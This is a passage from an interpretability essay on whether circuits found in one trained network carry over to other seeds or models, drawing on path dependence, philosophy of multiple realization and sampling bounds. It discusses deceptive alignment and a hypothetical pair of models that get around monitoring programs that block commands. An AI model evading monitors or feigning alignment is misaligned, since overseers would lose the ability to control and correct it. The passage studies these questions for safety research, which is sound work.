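The two networks each use one ReLU unit, and the units' inputs differ only in sign, which counts as a match under Yamins and Nayebi's definition for ReLU. When a = 3 and b = 5, deleting the unit changes the first network's output from 5 to 3 but leaves the second's at 5.

Some of the evidence for variety comes from easy tasks, where the principle predicts it. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that recurrent networks with identical settings fell into a few classes with different dynamics. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on one task with the same loss function developed several different internal structures, although the group of units that produced one of the rhythms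 stayed relatively independent in most runs.

Language models are a better test because predicting text is hard. Bali and colleagues found that the mid-depth dip in the stability of heads was larger in deeper models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if harder tasks and better models always meant less variation. Weight decay made the heads more consistent on the same task, so task difficulty can't be the only influence.

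Cao and Yamins could reply that they expect similarity only in functionally relevant respects. A task that is hard as a whole can still allow many ways of doing its parts. For example, a previous-token head can be in any layer before the induction head that uses it. That is fair, but it makes the principle hard to refute unless someone says in advance which differences are relevant.

### Path dependence and motives

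The factors discussed so far are where training starts and what it rewards. The outcome may also depend on what happens during training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how strongly a finished model's behavior depends on exactly how its training unfolded. If path dependence is high, the circuits a model happens to learn early shape what it learns later and survive to the end of training. If it is low, later circuits replace the early ones and nearly all runs arrive at the same result.

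Hebbar and Hubinger care about this because a model may behave well in training for different reasons. It may have the goals its developers intended, or it may have other goals and behave well to avoid being changed. The second case is called deceptive alignment. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a talk by Hubinger, explains that behavior alone can't show which kind of model a training run has produced. We also need to know which kind training tends to find among models that perform equally well.

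| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds that behave alike | Their motives may differ | Their motives are probably the same |
| A check halfway through training | Probably still holds at the end | A late reorganization may overturn it |
| Two labs with slightly different recipes | May get different motives | Probably get the same motive |

Low path dependence would make models more predictable but not necessarily safer. If training tends to find deceptive models, nearly every run would produce one. High path dependence would give developers a chance to intervene early, but a method that worked for one lab might not work for another.

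The properties in the table's rows need not occur together. Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish consistency over time from consistency between runs and leave open whether increasing one reduces the other. Comparing seeds tests only part of their definition, because a thousand seeds could all produce the same mechanism even though a small, deliberate change to the early training data would have produced a different one.

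When He and colleagues trained a network on modular addition using only three quarters of the pairs, accuracy on the rest fell from about 5 percent to zero while the network memorized, and rose toward 100 percent much later. By their account, the frequencies in each unit were already competing during memorization, and the leading one then kept growing while weight decay removed the others. Someone who inspected the weights halfway through training could often have predicted the final frequencies, even though test accuracy at that point showed no sign of general learning.

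The evidence from language models is mixed. Comments under Hebbar and Hubinger's post cite induction heads, which form at about the same point in training across many model sizes, as a sign of low path dependence. But McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models split into two clusters with different strategies, although they all started from the same pretrained weights. One commenter notes that a single clear difference between runs is enough to show path dependence, while ruling it out would require showing that the models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

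The same commenter expects some training processes to be more path dependent than others. Huang and colleagues' results support this for recurrent networks, where width and regularization changed how much networks trained from different seeds differed. Developers may therefore be able to choose training recipes that make runs more consistent, whether or not training is path dependent in general.

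None of these experiments measured motives. Schreiber and Goldstein came closest when they compared emergent misalignment across seeds, but they judged the models by their answers. A deceptively aligned model would give the same answers as a sincere one until it had a reason not to.

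## What a finding in one model supports about another

Suppose two separately trained language models both tend to get around anything that would keep them from finishing a task. If a monitoring program blocks a command, each model tries to get the same result another way. Researchers examine one model and find a direction in its activations that tracks the risk of an interruption. The model picks actions that lower this risk, and when the researchers remove the direction, it no longer gets around the monitor. The other model has no such direction, only a large collection of habits, such as trying a different command after an error message.

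We can call these two imaginary models the planning model and the habit model. Researchers who have examined only the planning model don't know that the habit model works differently. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s about what people in this position can infer from shared behavior, mostly using pain as their example. What the researchers can infer also depends, statistically, on how many training runs they have examined.

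### Different bases for one disposition

In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argue that every disposition has a causal basis, that the disposition is distinct from that basis, and that the disposition itself causes nothing because the basis produces all the effects.

If a disposition is distinct from its basis, the same disposition can have different bases in different things. For example, two garden gates can both tend to swing shut, one because it has a spring and the other because its hinges are slanted. If the tendency to swing shut were the same thing as having a spring, the gate with slanted hinges could not have it.

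So something inside the habit model must make it evade monitors, but it need not resemble what researchers found in the planning model. The claim that dispositions cause nothing is more controversial, since other philosophers hold that a vase's fragility helps cause it to break. This dispute hardly matters here, because researchers can edit only weights and activations. Even if it is true that the model evades monitors because it is disposed to, that explanation doesn't identify which weights or activations to edit.

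### A basis for each kind of creature

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 against identifying pain with a brain state (quoted in Kim 1992, *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*). Anyone who does so must find one physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all have when in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. Putnam thought it very unlikely that such a state exists.

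David Lewis replied in a 1969 review that a mental term may stand for different brain states in different species, or even individuals, according to the abstract in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*. "Pain" then works like "the mayor", which refers to a different person in each town. This let him still identify mental states with physical states. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis still calls mental states identical to neural states, but only contingently, so the state that is pain in humans could have played another role.

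On this view, we have to know which population a creature belongs to before we can say which of its states is pain. In later work, Lewis said the population should preferably be ours, include the creature, not make the creature an exception, and be a natural kind such as a species, though these criteria can conflict. He imagined a Martian who reacts to injury as we do, but whose pain consists of fluid filling cavities in his feet. He also imagined a madman in whom the state that is pain in other humans has quite different causes and effects. Lewis counted both as being in pain.

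A training run could resemble Lewis's madman. Suppose that almost every run of a recipe develops a direction that represents the risk of interruption and uses it to avoid interruptions, but one run develops the direction and never acts on it. If the population is all runs of the recipe, Lewis's approach implies that this run also has the goal of avoiding interruptions. A probe would detect the direction in this run, but deleting the direction would not change the model's behavior.

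It is also unclear whether the right population for a language model is all transformers, all runs of one training recipe, or all copies of one set of weights. If the planning model and the habit model came from the same recipe, then all runs of that recipe would be too broad a population to share one basis. We would then have to consider each model separately, as the 1969 reply allows for "different individuals".

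### Jade and generalization

Putnam and many others argued that because the same mental state can have different physical bases, psychology is a separate science that can't be reduced to brain science. Kim accepts that the bases vary but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. His main example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures.

Suppose people have observed millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, and then find from the records that every piece was jadeite. The observations are good evidence that jadeite is green, but they have no bearing on nephrite, the other mineral called jade. Kim concludes that "jade is green" is not projectible, meaning that the green pieces already observed do not support expecting the next piece of jade to be green.

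He supports this with an argument about cheap confirmation:

1. Observe many Fs that are G, and conclude that all Fs are G.
2. The same observations also fit the claim that everything that is F or H is G, whatever H is.
3. That claim implies that all Hs are G.

If the second step counted as confirmation, someone could confirm that all bicycles are green by looking only at jadeite. But Kim does not object to every category defined with "or". All emeralds are either African or non-African, and green emeralds from Africa still support the prediction that emeralds from elsewhere are green, because the two groups are alike in the relevant ways.

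Pain could be like jade, a single name for two different minerals. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. This effect depends on how human brains work, so if Martians have a very different mechanism for pain, the human results give no reason to expect anxiety in them too. Kim bases this on the causal inheritance principle, his name for the claim that an instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of its physical basis in that case. If the bases have different powers, so do the pains. Psychology would then divide into separate theories for humans, reptiles and Martians, each reducible to the physiology of its own creatures.

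A result that depends on the mechanism behind the behavior in either the planning model or the habit model is therefore no evidence about the other. Removing the direction works in the planning model because that model contains the direction. More experiments of this kind on the planning model would not provide evidence about the habit model, just as testing more jadeite would not provide evidence about nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

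Researchers extending a finding from one training run to another have to ask whether the runs are alike in the respects that the claim depends on. Separately trained modular-addition networks, for example, use different frequencies. If deleting frequency 17 raises the loss in one network, it is reasonable to predict that deleting one of the next network's own key frequencies will raise its loss, but not that deleting frequency 17 will.

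One objection is that members of the same species also differ, and that one person's brain changes over time. Kim replies that neuroscientists look for neural bases common to a whole species because they have good reason to think these differences are limited. He calls it fortunate that humans do not differ more in psychologically relevant ways. If they did, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain, but studying human brains in general might not be worth the effort. Researchers find out whether differences between neural networks are similarly limited by comparing networks trained from different random seeds.

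### Fodor's defense

Fodor, in *Special Sciences* (1974), defends sciences whose kinds do not match any physical kind. He points out that new specialized disciplines have appeared at least as often as existing ones have been reduced. Kim reconstructs the argument from two premises: reducing a science such as psychology to physics requires matching each of its kinds to a physical kind, and a mixed list of physical states, such as "this state in humans or that one in octopuses", is not a physical kind. It follows that psychology is irreducible, although its laws may be perfectly good.

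Economists, for example, can predict that people will spend less when they expect prices to fall, whether the money consists of coins, notes or entries in a bank's computer. They don't need to find a physical property that all money shares, because something is money if people use it as money, and the prediction depends on that use.

Anything in pain is in one of the various states that can underlie pain, and anything in one of those states is in pain. Kim asks how pain can then be a respectable kind if the mixed list of those states isn't one. Fodor (1997), in *Special sciences: Still autonomous after all these years*, responded that this objection demands an answer to an impossible question, why there is anything except physics. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds that Fodor's defense wavers between epistemological autonomy, which concerns what scientists can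 discover and explain without physics, and metaphysical autonomy, which concerns whether the laws themselves are independent of physics. According to another paper with the same title, Loewer thinks we can have all the explanation and confirmation we need without independent laws.

Researchers can discover regularities in behavior without knowing the mechanism. They might find, for example, that one model gets around monitors more often when the instructions stress finishing the task. To expect the same of another model whose mechanism is unknown, they need a reason why the regularity should hold across mechanisms. The models' training might provide one. If developers rewarded both models for finishing tasks, both should respond to instructions about finishing, even if their mechanisms differ.

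Other philosophers also dispute the conclusion about jade and pain. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock rejects the claim that psychological kinds can't be scientific kinds if their bases vary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, some reductionists doubt that the bases do vary, and part of that dispute is about how finely to describe brains.

Fodor's position is most convincing for claims about behavior, because a regularity in behavior may have a common cause outside the models, such as their training. Kim's is most convincing for claims about interventions. The effect of deleting a component depends on the component, so similar training is only an indirect reason to expect the same effect in another model. The table applies this distinction to a case where researchers know the planning model's mechanism but only the habit model's behavior.

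| Claim about the habit model | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Something inside it makes it get around monitors | The shared behavior |
| It will get around monitors in situations like those tested | The shared behavior |
| It will also do so in quite different situations | A shared basis, or tests in those situations |
| A probe for the risk of interruption will give a warning | A shared basis and a way to find the matching direction |
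| Removing that direction will stop the behavior | A shared basis and no second mechanism that takes over |

The last row reflects Kim's remark that to control both when a state occurs and when it does not, an engineer needs a physical condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the state in that system. A single system may also have several mechanisms for the same state. If the planning model also had the habits, removing the direction would still leave it a way to get past the monitor.

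### Training runs are the sample

In the jade example, millions of observations supported no conclusion about nephrite because all of them came from jadeite. Researchers who test a circuit on thousands of prompts in one model have the same sampling problem if they want to know about models trained with other seeds. They have a large sample of that model's behavior but a sample of only one model from its training recipe.

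More prompts cannot make up for too few runs. Suppose that researchers measure how often an intervention succeeds, using R runs and P different prompts for each run. If the true success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ_run, and the outcomes for single prompts vary within a run with a standard deviation of σ_prompt, the overall average has a variance of

σ_run² / R + σ_prompt² / (R · P).

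Suppose the success rate averages around 50 percent and has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs. Single outcomes then have a standard deviation of about 50 points. With 2,500 prompts on one run, the standard error of the estimated average is √(100 + 1), or about 10 points, and even a million prompts on that run would leave it at about 10. Spreading the 2,500 prompts over ten runs reduces it to √(10 + 1), or about 3.3 points.

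The calculation is even simpler for a mechanism that a run either has or lacks. Let q be the share of all possible runs of the recipe that lack it. The probability that n independent runs all have it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is so large that this probability is below 5 percent, n runs without an exception would be a surprising coincidence, and we can reject that value of q. The largest value we can't reject is the 95 percent upper bound:

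q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs examined, all with the mechanism | Upper bound on the share of runs without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For more than a few runs, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs, so halving it takes about twice as many runs. Exceptions raise the bound quickly. It is 66 percent if one of five runs lacks the mechanism, and 9.1 percent if one of fifty does.

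None of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on permutations of five objects used the six-dimensional representation, so by the formula, at most 5.8 percent of such runs should use it. Among the 100 fine-tuned BERT models, the cluster that relied most on word overlap had 12 models. If 12 percent of all such runs belong to that cluster, a sample of five runs would miss it 53 percent of the time, and researchers would need 24 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

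A bound of 95 percent for one run does not mean that the run is uninformative. The bound is deliberately cautious. Someone who initially considers every value of q equally likely should expect the next run to have the mechanism with a probability of

(n + 1) / (n + 2),

which is 67 percent after one run, 86 percent after five and 98 percent after fifty. Theory can justify more confidence than this. For example, Morwani and colleagues' proof that networks with the largest margin use single-frequency units is a reason to expect such units in the next modular-addition network, apart from how many networks anyone has examined. There is no comparable theorem for a circuit in a large language model.

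### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to one fixed recipe, and the runs must be independent draws from it. If researchers discard runs that failed or keep training until they get the network they want, the bound applies only to runs that would pass the same selection.

Shared starting points also reduce the number of independent runs. D'Amour and colleagues' 100 language models came from only five pretraining seeds. If pretraining decides whether a mechanism forms, those models count as five independent runs, and the bound rises from 3 percent to 45 percent. The many fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that share a direction for emergent misalignment would likewise count as one.

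Researchers must also decide what counts as the mechanism before they look at the results. For example, the description of the five Mistral pairs as one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10 comes from looking at those pairs, and some description will fit almost any five results. To apply the bound, researchers would have to test the description on new seeds.

Finally, the formula assumes that the test for the mechanism makes no mistakes. Suppose that it always detects a mechanism that is present, but also reports one in a share f of the runs that lack it. A run then tests positive with a probability of 1 − q(1 − f), and the bound becomes

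q = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / (1 − f).

With f = 0.5, the bound rises from 45 to 90 percent for five runs and from 5.8 to 11.6 percent for fifty. As f approaches 1, the results no longer limit q, however many runs there are. Sutter and colleagues came close to this case when they used very flexible maps and found the algorithm in networks with random weights, which had not learned it.

Untrained networks are therefore a useful check on f. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two popular methods fail this check. Sparse autoencoders and saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most) both give plausible interpretations of untrained networks.

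### Why public models are not a random sample

Trott finds no clear principle for what a representative sample of language models would be, so it is unclear how researchers who study several public models could apply the same arithmetic to language models in general. He compares the problem to one in cognitive science, where many claims about human thinking came from studies of English speakers in Western, industrialized countries.

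The models in public use are unrepresentative in several ways. Developers choose which models to release partly by how the models behave, so mechanisms that help a model pass the developers' tests are probably more common among released models than among all training runs. Researchers can examine the internals only of models whose weights they can obtain. Biderman and colleagues note that where developers have described their training data, it is often at least 90 percent English. Researchers still usually present their findings as facts about language models in general.

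Public models are also related to one another. Many are fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model, and others share data or design. Suppose 20 public models all have a certain circuit. If the models were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of models without the circuit would be 14 percent. If they belong to four families, each of which inherited the circuit from its own common ancestor, the effective sample size is four and the bound is 53 percent.

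Future models may be trained with recipes that nobody has used yet. Past training runs, however many, can't put a statistical limit on how often a new recipe will produce a different mechanism. Predicting that a finding will hold in such models therefore requires an argument that the change in recipe doesn't affect the mechanism.

### What may carry over

How well a finding in one model applies to another depends on whether it consists of a location in the network, a circuit, an algorithm attributed to the network, or a method for finding the mechanism again.

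| Kind of claim | Example | Other runs or models |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Heads 8.4 and 10.10 decide which name comes next in the seed 21 model | The four other Mistral seeds each used a different pair |
| Circuit | One head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10 decide the name | True of all five Mistral seeds, but GPT-2 Small needed three heads |
| Algorithm | The network adds angles on several circles | Nanda and colleagues found this in all five runs, with different frequencies |
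| Method | Subtract average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones to find a refusal direction | It produced a working direction in each of five models, which the researchers computed separately |

The exact location of a mechanism is useful only for copies of the same weights. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects. They write that this is the wrong level of description if the neurons involved vary, and that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays constant. They add that in a variety of settings even the high-level mechanism varies, so a more abstract description may not stay constant either.

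Abstract descriptions also leave out details needed for an intervention, such as which frequencies to delete. Researchers can find these details by applying a method to the new model, if the method works there, as it did for refusal directions at different depths.

A method is only useful if it can also give a negative result. In the habit model, subtracting average activations would still produce some direction, because two averages are almost never identical. Researchers would learn that it was the wrong direction only by removing it and seeing that the model still got around the monitor. They therefore need to repeat both the search and the test that confirmed the finding in the first model.

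Trott suggests two signs that a mechanism is likely to recur in other models, both taken from induction heads. First, their function is defined by the tokens the model processes, not by a concept researchers introduced, and it clearly helps predict the next token. Second, the same operation may extend to more abstract repetitions, which would make it useful for more than one task. By these standards, a head that attends to the previous token is a good candidate, while a direction for the risk of interruption is more doubtful, since it would help predict far less of the training text. These signs are reasons to look for a mechanism in other models, but each candidate still needs testing.

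### One model or many runs

For a model that millions of people use, it may not matter how other training runs turned out, because every copy has the same weights and therefore the same mechanisms. A developer who wants to know how often this model gets around monitors, and what happens when someone removes a direction, needs a sample of prompts rather than seeds. Trott borrows the terms "idiographic" for research that describes an individual case and "nomothetic" for research that looks for general laws. He thinks interpretability research mostly aims for general laws, although it studies individual models.

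Even a finding about one model may not hold as developers keep training it. An autoencoder made for an early checkpoint of Pythia-70m failed on the finished model from the same run. The claim "this model has a direction for the risk of interruption" therefore applies only to one set of weights, and developers have to test it again after further training.

Biderman and colleagues argue for studying many training runs. They consider it more scientific to ask why a model developed a behavior than to explain why a finished model gave a certain output. They accept that the second kind of explanation is useful, for instance to companies that want assurance about a product. But an account of the training process can apply to every model that the process produces, rather than to only one set of weights.

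Biderman and colleagues illustrate the difference between claims about a model and claims about its training recipe with data attribution, which looks for the training examples responsible for a behavior. Researchers can ask which examples would matter if they shuffled the data and trained the model again, or how much each example influenced this particular model, given the order in which it saw them. The answers can differ because examples seen late in training have more influence, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two questions. Claims about circuits are ambiguous in the same way when researchers don't specify whether they mean the model or its recipe.

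Studying training can also correct a mistake about a single model. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one category, and researchers once hoped these neurons would explain how the classifiers work. Later experiments showed that this selectivity could harm performance, and Biderman and colleagues describe it as a leftover from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network could easily mistake these neurons for an important part of its mechanism.

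Experiments on training can also provide stronger evidence of causes. Biderman and colleagues cite a case in which language models suddenly developed an internal structure for syntax, and their grammatical ability then jumped. Researchers changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it had caused the jump. In another case, a team trained hundreds of small models and compared their attention patterns with their behavior on unfamiliar data.

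Some safety researchers argue that models are already in use, so nobody can wait for a theory of training, and that fixes to finished models prevent harm now. In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues agree that such fixes are often necessary, but they blame reliance on them for recurring failures, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Others think training is too random for any theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that genetics and thermodynamics successfully use statistics to study random processes.

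These arguments don't show that theories of training will apply to the largest models, and most of the experiments behind them used much smaller ones. If a model that people already use behaves dangerously, it is better to examine that model, because fifty other training runs could all lack the mechanism that causes the behavior. Findings in one model are weak support for claims about models that don't exist yet, such as a promise that a certain probe will detect deception in the next version. For those claims, replicating the findings in other models is worth the effort.

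Training a frontier model fifty times would be too expensive. Developers can train many small models with the same kind of recipe, but applying the results to a frontier model assumes that size doesn't affect the mechanism. They can also repeat an internal test on each successor model, which they will train anyway. If the mechanism recurs, it has persisted despite changes to both the seed and the recipe. If it doesn't, developers can't tell from the comparison which change was responsible. They could report these repeated tests in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Someone would still have to check the 2026 system cards to see whether any developer has done so.
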